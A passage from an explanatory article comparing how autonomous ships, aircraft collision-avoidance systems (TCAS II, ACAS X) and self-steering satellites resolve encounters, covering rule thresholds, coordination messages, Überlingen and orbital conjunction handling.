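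Rule 14 solves the corridor game because both ships follow the same instruction. Rules 13 and 15 solve the doorway game by giving the ships different roles.

Right of way depends on vessel type and visibility as well as on the ships' relative positions. A ship under engine power must keep clear of sailing vessels, vessels that are fishing and vessels that cannot manoeuvre. In fog, when ships detect each other only by radar, neither has right of way, and both must take avoiding action.

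### One degree of disagreement

Suppose a tanker is heading north at 10 knots. A container ship three nautical miles away is approaching from behind and to the right at 15 knots, on a course slightly west of north-north-west. If neither changes course or speed, they will collide in about 22 minutes. Until then, the container ship stays at 112.5° from the tanker's bow, exactly on the boundary between crossing and overtaking.

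If the container ship is overtaking, it must give way. If the ships are crossing, the tanker must give way, because it has the container ship on its starboard side. Suppose the tanker's software measures the angle as 113° and classifies the container ship as overtaking, so the tanker holds its course. The container ship's software measures the angle as 112° and classifies the ships as crossing, so the container ship holds its course too. Each program has applied the rules correctly to its own measurement.

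An error of one degree is easy to make. The tanker can measure the angle from its own bow, but the container ship has to estimate which way the tanker is pointing. If its software infers this from the tanker's track over the ground, a cross-current of 0.2 knots can shift the estimate by a degree. Professional Mariner's *Danger lurks to starboard II* notes that ships also yaw in waves and that the visible arc of a sidelight varies. Large ships broadcast their heading by radio transponder, and the two programs' results would match more often if both used the tanker's broadcast heading.

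The same disagreement would do no harm if the ship were approaching from the other's port quarter. It would have the other ship on its own starboard side, so it would have to give way under either rule.

### What the instruction for doubt changes

Under Rule 13, a ship in any doubt about whether it is overtaking must assume that it is. This applies only to the ship behind, so the container ship gives way and the tanker holds its course.

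A program that only compares a calculated angle of 112° with the 112.5° limit cannot detect when the result is doubtful. To follow the instruction, it needs an estimate of its own error, or at least a safety margin. The container ship's software could, for example, treat any angle above 109.5° as overtaking. The table shows how often the two ships would choose incompatible roles if each measurement had an independent error with a standard deviation of one degree.

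| True angle | Both hold, no margin | Both hold, 3° margin | Both give way, no margin | Both give way, 3° margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111° | 6% | 0.4% | 6% | 87% |
| 112.5° | 25% | under 0.1% | 25% | 50% |
| 114° | 6% | under 0.1% | 6% | 7% |

The margin almost eliminates the cases in which both ships hold their course, but it makes cases in which both give way much more common. That is usually the better mistake, because both ships act early. It can still be dangerous if the tanker turns right to pass behind the container ship while the container ship turns left to pass behind the tanker, because they then turn toward each other. Rule 8 requires each ship to keep checking that its action is working until the other is past and clear.

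If the software omits the instruction for doubt and both ships hold course and speed, Rule 17 is the remaining safeguard. Each ship is acting as the stand-on vessel, so each may manoeuvre once it is apparent that the other is not giving way. Under the crossing rules, the container ship should avoid turning to port, so it would probably turn to starboard, away from the tanker. The tanker's software has not classified the encounter as a crossing, so it has no such restriction. It could turn the tanker to port, which would take it clear, or to starboard, toward the container ship. By then, much of the time available to avoid a collision has also passed.

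### Roles that depend on how the encounter began

An overtaking ship remains the give-way vessel until it is past and clear, even if it moves out of the overtaking sector before then. The roles therefore depend on where the ships were when the encounter began, and the rules do not define that moment precisely.

Professional Mariner describes a collision between two crewed ships that went to an English court. The lookout on the slower ship first saw the other about three miles away and 30° behind the starboard beam, well inside the overtaking sector. The slower ship's crew thought the other ship was overtaking, while the faster ship's crew thought the ships were crossing. They collided 73 minutes after the first sighting. The trial judge ruled that the overtaking rule had not applied at first, because there was no risk of collision yet, and put 75% of the blame on the slower ship. The appeal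 court held that the faster ship had been overtaking and reversed the allocation. Two software teams could also disagree about how the rule applies, as these judges did with the evidence in front of them.

Professional Mariner's *Overtaking or crossing?* presents a hypothetical case in which a container ship tracks a tanker by radar from the tanker's overtaking sector, but first sees its lights from the crossing sector. Rules 13 to 17 apply only to ships in sight of each other, so the article concludes that the ships are crossing and the tanker must give way. The example is flawed because ships on steady collision courses keep the same bearing, and the container ship could not have changed sectors. The legal point still holds if either ship changes course between radar detection and sighting.

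Two machines can therefore disagree about an encounter even when their measurements are perfect. A program that assigns roles at first radar contact could class it as overtaking, while one that waits for a camera image classes it as crossing. The COLREGs also leave open whether an image from an uncrewed ship's camera counts as seeing the other vessel.

### Turning "early" and "substantial" into numbers

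Under Rule 8, a change of course should be large enough for the other ship to notice by eye or radar, and ships should avoid a series of small changes. A ship that used reciprocal avoidance and kept making small corrections would probably break this rule. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) explains that manoeuvres must be substantial and visible so that other ships can tell what a vessel intends to do.

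The rules call for early and substantial action, but they do not state how many degrees of course change are substantial or how many miles away is early. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) notes that the rules were written for human operators and set qualitative requirements. Programmers therefore have to choose the numbers themselves, and their choices differ.

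- *Staying on Spec* (2026) counts an encounter as head-on if the other ship approaches from within 10° of the bow. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) uses a criterion of 5° in its simulations. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because such a limit can apply to the other ship's bearing or to the angle between the two courses.
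- *VORRT-COLREGs* (2021) describes a planner that starts checking for a risk of collision when the other vessel comes within a fixed distance. A planner based on time would start checking a fast ship much further away than a slow one.
- In a sea experiment in *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2019), an autonomous vessel overtook another object with 127.3 metres to spare, about the margin its designers had set. The simulated ship in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance* kept more than 550 metres from other vessels.

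These choices can conflict even when both programs assign the ships the same roles and each complies with the rules by its own thresholds. Suppose the container ship must give way, and its software plans to turn one mile from the tanker, seven and a half minutes before the two would collide. The tanker's software is set to treat the container ship as not acting if it has not turned by a mile and a half. The tanker then turns first, as Rule 17 permits, and the container ship has to avoid a ship that is no longer holding its course.

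A harmless pass can also become dangerous when two ships' programs use different safe distances. Suppose two ships on opposite courses, each doing 12 knots, are due to pass starboard side to starboard side, 0.3 miles (about 550 metres) apart. Ship P's software treats anything under half a mile as a risk of collision, so it applies the head-on rule and turns 30° to starboard, across ship Q's path. Q's software classes 0.3 miles as safe and holds its course. If P turns when the ships are six miles apart, it crosses well ahead of Q and passes more than a mile clear on the other side. If P turns when they are only one mile apart, the gap shrinks from 550 metres to less than 60. If both programs had used either one of these thresholds, both ships would have turned or both would have held course.

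*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes verifying that algorithms interpret the COLREGs reliably as a major challenge. In *Quantifying protocol evaluation for autonomous collision avoidance*, Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues (2018) argue for more uniform criteria for when each rule starts and stops applying, and for a "road test" for autonomous vehicles. Shared criteria would remove the conflict between P and Q but not the one-degree problem, because any boundary can fall between two measurements.

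### Trials with copies, and a collision between rivals

No published sea trial seems to give numbers for encounters between ships with separately built avoidance systems. The largest set of encounters on the water comes from Woerner's MIT doctoral thesis, *Multi-contact protocol-constrained collision avoidance for autonomous marine vehicles*. Up to five autonomous vessels interacted at once in ten complex scenarios, which produced more than 6,150 encounters between pairs. The trials were meant to validate the thesis's own algorithms, so they were probably closer to one system meeting copies of itself than to separately built systems meeting each other.

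In *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation*, Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues (2025) built simulated ships that follow the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, while travelling between waypoints. They tested the ships in 4,049 critical traffic scenarios and report that simulations with many of them comply with the rules. But all the ships ran the same model, so they all applied the rules in the same way. They also note that there is no standard interactive simulation for comparing different makers' algorithms.

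Other researchers train with ships that do not react. In *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*, the learning ship is always the give-way vessel and the others travel in straight lines. This is a reasonable model of a stand-on ship that follows the rules. But the learning ship gets no practice with a ship that gives way at the same time, or with one that acts under Rule 17 because the learning ship has not given way.

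Drone boats from rival companies collided during a US Navy test off California in July 2025. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), one boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, another hit its starboard side and vaulted over the deck. The stalled boat was apparently a Saronic Corsair and the other apparently a BlackSea GARC, a model that can run autonomously or by remote control, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

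A boat adrift cannot give way, so the moving boat had to keep clear whatever its angle of approach, but it did not move aside. The reports do not suggest that the boats disagreed about their roles. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error were to blame, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software.

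### Three ships at once

The COLREGs assign roles for encounters between two ships, so a third ship can leave one of them with contradictory duties. For example, a ferry might be on a collision course with both a tanker on its starboard bow and a trawler, not fishing at the time, on its port bow. The ferry must give way to the tanker but hold its course and speed for the trawler.

A ship can even be give-way and stand-on at the same time. If three ships approach the same point from directions 120° apart, each must give way to the ship 30° off its starboard bow and hold course for the one 30° off its port bow. If all three turn to starboard in good time, they go round each other as if on a roundabout. If all three programs prioritise the duty to hold course, the ships meet in the middle unless Rule 17 requires them to act. The COLREGs do not specify which duty takes priority, although Rule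 2 allows ships to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

Some combinations of encounters are easier because the same manoeuvre suits each of them. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance* includes a simulation in which one ship approaches head-on while another crosses from starboard. The normal response to both is a turn to starboard, and the ship under test stayed at least 597 metres from the others. A third ship crossing from port would have been a harder test, because the rules would also have called for the ship under test to hold its course.

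*A COLREGs-Compliant Conflict Resolution Strategy for Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (2023) resolves conflicts among several vessels one pair at a time. This keeps the calculation simple, but a turn that resolves one conflict can create another, and two programs that take the pairs in different orders may choose different turns. In *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm*, an overtaking vessel passes on the port side, although the rules allow either, so that the ship ahead can still turn to starboard for a third vessel.

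In *Quantifying Good Seamanship For Autonomous Surface Vessel Performance Evaluation*, Stankiewicz, Heistand and Kobilarov write that tests of autonomous vessels are largely limited to one-on-one encounters. With more vessels, they argue, the rules can conflict so much that judging compliance becomes extremely subjective. They propose measuring good seamanship instead. This may be a fairer way to grade a single ship, but good seamanship is harder for other ships to predict than compliance with a fixed rule.

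### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The full text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The non-mandatory code took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). It applies to cargo ships and excludes warships, so it would not have covered the Navy's drone boats.

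The code keeps the existing right-of-way rules, so autonomous ships should comply with the COLREGs and have no privilege over conventional ships. Their navigation systems should act in time to avoid a collision without creating another intolerable risk. A human master should be responsible for the ship at all times and have the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre if nobody is on board. Operators should be able to override the navigation system immediately.

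The code's navigation chapter does not give numbers for what counts as early action, a substantial turn or a safe passing distance. Its section on testing calls for simulation and for component, integration and system tests, but does not mention encounters with another maker's system. Two approved ships could therefore have incompatible thresholds. The code says ships should log their automated decisions and keep the data for at least 30 days. After a collision, investigators could compare the two ships' logs, as the MIT and Cornell teams did with their cars.

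MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* gives the timetable for a mandatory version of the code. The committee's December 2026 session is due to set up a working group to plan an experience-building phase. IMO expects to develop the mandatory code in 2028 and adopt it by 1 July 2030. It would then enter into force on 1 January 2032.

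## Aircraft that exchange avoidance messages and aircraft that cannot

Two ships can reach different conclusions about which of them should give way, because each works out the roles from its own measurements. Large airliners settle the question by radio, using TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), a device that instructs pilots to climb or descend if air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. When two aircraft with TCAS II meet, their devices exchange short messages so that one climbs and the other descends. Each device can detect whether the other aircraft carries TCAS II, but not who or what is flying it.

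All large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), according to Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. Collisions are too rare to show which design works best. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the rate for jet transports at about one per 100 million flight hours. Engineers therefore compare designs in simulation and count near-collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

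### From the first alert to matching manoeuvres

Suppose airliners A and B are flying level toward each other at about 36,000 feet, closing at 900 knots. Each TCAS unit sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. The unit works out the distance from how long a reply takes, and the closing speed from successive replies.

Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the approximate time until the aircraft are closest. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA, a unit at this altitude warns its pilots of traffic when 48 seconds remain. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend", provided the aircraft are also close in altitude or soon will be. A and B are 12 nautical miles apart at 48 seconds and 8.75 nautical miles apart at 35 seconds.

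To choose a direction, A's unit calculates what would happen if A climbed and if A descended. It assumes the pilot reacts after five seconds, accelerates vertically at a quarter of *g* and then holds 1,500 feet per minute. Over 35 seconds, this moves the aircraft about 700 feet. The unit normally picks the direction that gives more separation, but it avoids sending A through B's altitude if the other direction gives enough separation. B's unit makes the same calculation for B. If one aircraft climbs and the other descends, they pass about 1,400 feet apart, but if both climb, their separation does not increase.

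Once A's unit has chosen to climb, it sends B's unit a message that means "do not climb". B's unit must then choose a downward advisory, but it sets the steepness of the descent itself. The messages repeat every second until the advisory ends. One unit usually detects the threat slightly earlier, so the other has already received a message when it chooses. Neither aircraft gains by misleading the other about its direction, whereas a robotaxi could gain by misleading another when both are trying to go first through a narrow gap.

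Occasionally both units select "climb" at the same moment. Each aircraft's transponder has a unique 24-bit address, and the unit with the higher address reverses its selection. This breaks the symmetry more reliably than the angle between two ships does, because comparing addresses involves no measurement and always gives both units the same result. The process works only if the messages arrive. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2013), in *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, write that a unit repeats a message 6 to 12 times within a tenth of a second if necessary, and that they know of no failure of this process in service.

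The messages also help when three aircraft meet. An aircraft between two others can signal the upper one not to descend and the lower one not to climb, and then level off.

### When the other aircraft cannot coordinate

TCAS II gives less protection against aircraft with simpler equipment, as the FAA's categories show.

| Equipment on the other aircraft | What TCAS II can do |
|---|---|
| No working transponder | Nothing, because it cannot detect the aircraft |
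| Transponder that does not report altitude | Warn of traffic |
| Transponder that reports altitude | Warn, and advise its own pilots to climb or descend |
| TCAS II | Warn, advise, and coordinate with the other unit |

When another aircraft reports its altitude but cannot coordinate, TCAS II projects that aircraft's present path in a straight line and uses the same calculation to choose a direction. If the other pilot then sees the conflict and manoeuvres in the same direction, TCAS II can only react, either by calling for a faster climb or descent or by reversing its advisory.

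The FAA cites safety studies in which TCAS reduced near-collisions to less than a tenth of the number without it. In the same studies, TCAS also caused a few near-collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

### A table that treats the other aircraft as random

Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory began work on a successor to TCAS, now called ACAS X, because the TCAS rules had become too complicated to revise easily. ACAS X looks up its advice in a large table computed in advance. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) describes an early version, in which each table entry covers one combination of the height difference, the two vertical speeds, the time to closest approach and the advisory already in force.

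In this model, the other aircraft has no goal and follows no rules. Every second, it receives a random vertical acceleration from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. It may swerve at any moment, but never in response to the first aircraft. The software still represents the other aircraft in the simplest way, as a moving object, but now accounts for many possible paths instead of one.

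The designers assigned a cost to each undesirable event. In the early version, a near-collision costs 1, an advisory 0.01, a reversal 0.01 and a call for a steeper manoeuvre 0.009. The computer looks for the actions with the lowest expected total cost, using a method called dynamic programming:

J_k(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J_{k−1}(s′) ].

Here *s* is the current situation, *a* is an action such as "climb", and C is the immediate cost of that action. T is the probability that the action leads to situation *s*′, and the sum runs over every *s*′. J_k is the lowest expected cost with *k* steps left. The calculation starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards, so each step uses costs that have already been calculated.

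In a much simplified version, altitude is divided into levels, and two aircraft have a near-collision, with a penalty of 1, if they are at the same level at closest approach. At each step, the other aircraft has a 60% chance of staying at its level, a 20% chance of moving up one level and a 20% chance of moving down one. If the two are at the same level with one step left, doing nothing has an expected penalty of 0.6. Climbing one level adds a penalty of 0.01 and fails only if the other aircraft also moves up, so its expected penalty is 0.01 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.21. Descending has the same expected penalty, and a fixed order of preference settles the tie. The computer stores 0.21 as the value of this situation.

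With two steps left, the penalty for climbing from the same level is only about 0.06, because there is usually time for a further correction. The penalty for doing nothing is 0.13. The real table covered 8.7 million situations, and a single processor core filled it in less than a minute. In one simulated encounter, the expected penalties were 0.012 for descending, 0.013 for waiting and 0.020 for climbing, so the system issued an instruction to descend.

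If the other aircraft is at nearly the same height and there is still time, the table advises waiting until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

The simplified example also shows why two copies of this system need to exchange messages. If both aircraft are flying level at the same height, both units look up the same entry and give the same instruction, as with the two identical robots at the doorway. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos point out that this happens even with perfect sensors.

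### A better description of the partner gave worse results

An aircraft carrying the same system is also trying to avoid a collision, so treating its movements as random is inaccurate. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos therefore computed a second table for pairs of cooperating aircraft, in which each unit looked up the best pair of manoeuvres and carried out its own half. They simulated 500,000 encounters with several combinations of table and messages, using a model built from radar data. The figures are near-collisions per million encounters.

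| How the system represents the other aircraft | Messages | Perfect sensors | Realistic sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperating copy | None | 7.7 | 165 |
| Random motion | None | 7.0 | 30 |
| A cooperating copy | Lower address chooses for both | Not tested | 15 |
| Random motion | As in TCAS | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| TCAS II, straight-line path | As in TCAS | 12 | 14 |

With perfect sensors and no messages, the two tables were about equally safe. The table for cooperating copies described the partner more accurately, but with realistic sensors it produced more than five times as many near-collisions as the table based on random motion. In one of these encounters, each unit calculated that its own aircraft was the higher one and relied on the other to climb, so both aircraft descended and came within 15 feet of each other vertically.

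The description of the partner's behaviour was correct, but each unit also relied on the partner having the same view of the situation. When the unit with the lower address chose for both aircraft, only its view was used, and the figure fell from 165 to 15. The random-motion table is not based on the other aircraft helping, so it alerts earlier, which may leave time to reverse a bad choice. It also produces more alerts, with each aircraft receiving one in about 41% of encounters, compared with about 30% under the cooperative table.

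Asmar and Kochenderfer later tested a more developed ACAS X on pairs of aircraft, again using a table computed for an aircraft that does not cooperate. They measured the risk of a near-collision as a share of the risk with no avoidance system on either aircraft.

| Pair | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| Two ACAS X units, no messages | 4.9% |
| Two ACAS X units, basic messages and tie-break | 1.1% |
| Two ACAS X units, with further coordination rules | 0.33% |
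| Two TCAS II units | 0.88% |
| ACAS X with the lower address, TCAS II with the higher | 0.37% |
| TCAS II with the lower address, ACAS X with the higher | 0.29% |

Even without messages, the system removed about 95% of the risk. But in about 60% of the near-collisions that remained, the aircraft would have missed each other if neither had carried the system. Basic messages cut the remaining risk by more than three quarters.

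Pairs with TCAS on one aircraft and ACAS X on the other did about as well as pairs with ACAS X on both, although the two systems choose their advisories in very different ways. This is encouraging for systems with different designs, but it is weaker evidence about separately built ones, because Lincoln Laboratory helped develop both systems and deliberately kept the TCAS message procedure in ACAS X.

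The random-motion model has a weakness that the further coordination rules partly correct. In one encounter without those rules, the aircraft with the higher address had just begun to obey the tie-break. The other aircraft's unit had not yet detected the change, and its table did not allow for one, so it reversed its own advisory and later reversed it again. The aircraft passed 35 feet apart vertically. One of the added rules forbids such a reversal for 10 seconds after a conflicting message if the aircraft are within 200 feet vertically. With that rule, they passed 385 feet apart. The rule in effect adds back the information that the other aircraft is probably about to move.

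### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft over Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. Both aircraft carried working TCAS units, which had coordinated correctly.

According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the Boeing's unit issued a traffic warning 50 seconds before the collision and an instruction to descend 36 seconds before. The Boeing's crew obeyed, and the Tupolev's unit issued an instruction to climb. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) relates that within seconds of that advisory, a Swiss air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend because of crossing traffic, and repeated the instruction when they did not answer. One crew member remarked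 that TCAS said to climb and another that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew descended.

The coordination message "do not climb" depends on what the sending unit has advised its pilots to do, not on what they actually do. While the Tupolev descended, its unit would have kept sending the Boeing a restriction that made sense only if the Tupolev was climbing. The Boeing's unit also received the Tupolev's falling altitude, which was evidence that the plan had failed, but the software did not allow the necessary reversal. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that the collision would not have happened if TCAS had detected that one crew was not complying and had instructed the Boeing to climb instead.

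The crews also faced a coordination game with two possible conventions. If both had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. If both had followed only the controller, the Tupolev would have descended and the Boeing would probably have stayed level above it. They collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

The rules of the time did not settle which convention applied. Under US regulations, pilots were to follow TCAS if it conflicted with the controller, but the regulations of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) did not address such conflicts, according to Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (2012). The accident investigators found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, according to the Aviation Safety Network.

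The German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report* (BFU, 2004) concludes that crews must obey a TCAS advisory without delay, because the system makes sense only if all crews worldwide rely on it. Under current FAA guidance, pilots should follow the advisory, and controllers should not contradict one that a pilot has reported. A controller can still give a conflicting instruction in the seconds before the pilot reports the advisory.

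### Reversing when the other crew does not comply

A similar conflict between TCAS and controller instructions had nearly caused two Japan Airlines jets to collide in January 2001. According to Albright, the jets carried 677 people and missed each other by 35 feet.

The version of TCAS then coming into use, 7.0, could already reverse its advisories between two equipped aircraft. It had trouble when one crew did not follow its advisory, so that both aircraft were climbing or both were descending, close together in altitude. Version 7.1, whose standard appeared in 2008, added a check for this "vertical chase". The unit with the lower address can reverse its own advisory and send a new message, and the other unit then reverses too. At Überlingen, the reversed advisories would have been for the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to keep descending.

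The new check relies on what the aircraft are doing, so the unit does not need to know why a crew has disobeyed. It also works when an aircraft without TCAS moves the wrong way. But TCAS allows only one such reversal in a coordinated encounter. If the disobedient crew began following its original advisory just as the other aircraft reversed, both would again be heading the same way, and TCAS could not reverse a second time.

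Asmar and Kochenderfer simulated encounters in which one of the two crews did not respond at all. The table gives the remaining risk.

| Pair | Both crews respond | Crew with higher address does not | Crew with lower address does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two TCAS II units | 0.88% | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Two ACAS X units | 0.33% | 2.9% | 3.8% |

ACAS X remained safer than TCAS II, but its risk rose roughly nine- to twelvefold. The simulated crews flew on without following their advisories, whereas the Tupolev's crew did the opposite of its advisory, which is presumably more dangerous.

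The rule against early reversals works well when the other crew is about to comply, but it delays the correction when that crew is not. If the crew of the aircraft with the higher address did not respond, the remaining risk was 2.9% with the rule and 2.5% without it.

### Versions for drones and small aircraft

The ACAS X family of systems includes Xa for commercial airliners, Xu for large uncrewed aircraft, sXu for small ones, and Xr for helicopters and urban air transport, according to *ACAS X* from MGHPCC, a computing centre in Massachusetts.

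A drone has no pilot on board to look out for aircraft without transponders. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that ACAS X can use radar, cameras and infrared sensors as well as transponder replies. The sensors can locate another aircraft, but they don't let the two aircraft agree on which one climbs. A drone that detects a glider by camera must therefore avoid it without coordination, even if the drone's sensors are excellent.

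The airliner version keeps the TCAS message procedure because aircraft using the two systems will share the sky for the foreseeable future. Small aircraft often cannot carry the equipment that sends these messages because it is expensive and needs a lot of power. Asmar and Kochenderfer describe an alternative for light aircraft that uses ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived positions. This alternative also sends coordination messages, but is less reliable than the procedure on large aircraft.

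A small drone and an airliner can both carry a version of ACAS X and still be unable to coordinate fully. Full coordination depends on whether each can receive the other's restriction and is bound to respect it.

### What it helps to know about the other aircraft

When a unit detects that the other aircraft has compatible equipment, it can send a restriction that the other unit will respect, which prevents both units from choosing the same direction. This does not improve the unit's predictions of what the other aircraft will do. In the version of ACAS X that Asmar and Kochenderfer tested, the table is the same whether or not the other aircraft has an avoidance system, and the messages only limit which table entries the unit may use.

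A TCAS unit identifies another device, but this falls short of full recognition because the device does not usually fly the aircraft. A crew, a remote pilot or an autopilot acts on the advisory, and the message contains no information about which it is or how quickly it will respond.

When Asmar and Kochenderfer delayed one pilot's response by two seconds, the remaining risk for a pair of ACAS X units rose from 0.33% to between 0.74% and 0.80%. A drone that carried out its advisories automatically could save most of the five seconds that the model allows a pilot, adding up to 125 feet of separation at 1,500 feet per minute. A drone whose remote pilot had to approve each manoeuvre could be slower than an airliner. The label "uncrewed" would not distinguish between these two drones, so a message giving the response time would be more useful.

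## Satellites that steer themselves under different operators

Two airliners can agree over a direct link, within a second, which of them climbs. Satellites of rival operators usually have no such link, so their plans pass through computers on the ground, often with hours of delay. Every tracked object has a catalogue number, so identifying the other satellite is rarely difficult. A satellite's software is more likely to lack the other satellite's plan for the next few hours.

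Satellites also have no equivalent of the rules that assign roles to ships. Borowitz, Gunter and colleagues write in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management* that there are no broadly agreed guidelines on which operator should act on a collision warning, or whether anyone must.

### When a close approach calls for action

A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. Satellites in low orbit travel at about 7.5 km/s, so avoidance has to begin hours ahead, when both positions are still uncertain. Newman and Hejduk explain in *Automating Maneuvers* that the US military's 19th Space Defense Squadron compares operators' predicted orbits with its catalogue of satellites and debris every eight hours. If it finds a conjunction, it sends the operators a message with both objects' positions, velocities and uncertainties.

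From these data, an operator calculates the probability of collision. Suppose the uncertainty is the same in every direction across the line of approach, with a standard deviation of σ, and the objects touch if their centres come within a distance R. If R is much smaller than σ, the probability for a predicted miss distance d is approximately

p = (R² / 2σ²) · exp(−d² / 2σ²).

Most operators move a satellite when p exceeds 1 in 10,000. SpaceX (2026), which runs the Starlink constellation, told the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that its satellites move when p reaches 3 in 10 million. The table compares the two thresholds when R is 5 m and σ is 100 m.

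| Predicted miss | Probability of collision | Typical operator | Starlink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 1 in 5,900 | Moves | Moves |
| 300 m | 1 in 72,000 | Waits | Moves |
| 400 m | 1 in 2.4 million | Waits | Moves |
| 500 m | 1 in 215 million | Waits | Waits |

A low probability can also result from poor data. If σ is 1,000 m instead of 100 m, a predicted miss of 200 m gives a collision probability of 1 in 82,000, and the typical operator waits. Newman and Hejduk warn that the probability alone is often not enough to judge the risk.

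### How a Starlink satellite plans its manoeuvres

Starlink satellites mostly steer themselves. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* (Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. About every ten minutes, the satellite recalculates its orbit and projects it 48 hours ahead. If it would drift out of its assigned box, it plans a small corrective burn. As SpaceX has made these boxes smaller, the burns have become frequent, often daily.

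The satellite then checks the planned path for collisions. The military screens a deliberately large volume around each Starlink satellite, so the resulting messages cover most nearby objects, including harmless ones. The satellite stores this local part of the catalogue on board and can test a new path against the objects it might meet. If the path is too risky, the software changes it and tests again.

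The ordinary planner can no longer change a planned burn in the last twelve hours before it, when only the collision-avoidance software can. This limit is three hours for a satellite climbing to its working orbit or descending from it. A satellite in its working orbit typically carries out a manoeuvre within about five hours of finalising it.

The procedure works well for debris, whose path is fairly predictable. If the other object can steer, the excerpt contains only the path its operator last submitted.

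### Two sensible moves that cancel out

Suppose satellites A and B, from different operators, are due to meet at the same height. Each can stay at that height, rise by 500 m or drop by 500 m. The table gives the height difference when they meet.

| | B stays | B rises | B drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stays | 0 m | 500 m | 500 m |
| A rises | 500 m | 0 m | 1,000 m |
| A drops | 500 m | 1,000 m | 0 m |

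Either satellite can avoid the collision by raising its orbit, but if both do, they are on course to collide again. Two satellites running the same program could easily both rise, like the identical robots at the doorway.

Most satellites avoid a collision by speeding up or slowing down slightly, so that they reach the crossing point early or late. The same problem arises, because two satellites that both arrive a tenth of a second late still arrive together.

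Because of the delay in sharing plans, neither operator sees the other's choice in time. Suppose a message sent at noon warns both satellites of the conjunction, and both rise at five in the afternoon. The next screening is at eight, and neither operator finds out until then that the gap has closed again. Both satellites may then react in the same way a second time. If an operator finalises a plan at a random moment and the burn follows five hours later, the next screening begins too late in three cases out of eight. Newman and Hejduk advise allowing 16 hours, in case a plan misses one screening and has to wait for the next.

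Hejduk and colleagues conclude that two automated constellations with short planning times cannot resolve their conjunctions safely under this system. Even an agreement that satellite A always moves to avoid satellite B is not enough, because while A rises, B may rise by the same amount in an unrelated routine correction.

### The comparison with Iridium and Cosmos

Hejduk and colleagues write that a very similar scenario led to the 2009 collision between the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251. The comparison is only partly right, because Cosmos 2251, the Russian satellite, was long defunct according to Kelso's *Analysis of the Iridium 33-Cosmos 2251 Collision* (2009), so it could not have manoeuvred.

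KeepTrack (2026) reports that Iridium 33 fired its thrusters twice, eight hours before impact, to raise its orbit by about eight metres. The burns were not meant to avoid a collision. Without them, the satellites would have passed about 230 metres apart. Such a small change can matter this much because a higher orbit takes longer to complete. A satellite raised by h falls behind where it would have been by about 3πh per revolution. Here that is about 75 metres per revolution, or about 360 metres over nearly five revolutions.

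Iridium did not know precisely where Cosmos 2251 was, and the military trackers were unaware of Iridium's burns. The collision is good evidence that unshared plans are dangerous, but not that two avoidance systems can cancel each other out.

An incident in late 2025 is a closer match, since both satellites were working. SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes a Starlink satellite that was due to pass about 9,000 metres from another operator's satellite. Five hours before the closest approach, the other satellite manoeuvred without its operator sharing the plan, and the predicted distance fell to about 60 metres. SpaceX detected the change with its satellites' star trackers, cameras normally used to determine which way a satellite is pointing. The Starlink satellite planned an avoidance manoeuvre within an hour. This account comes from SpaceX's announcement of its own tracking service, but it shows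 that an eight-hour screening cycle would have been little help.

### One side does all the moving

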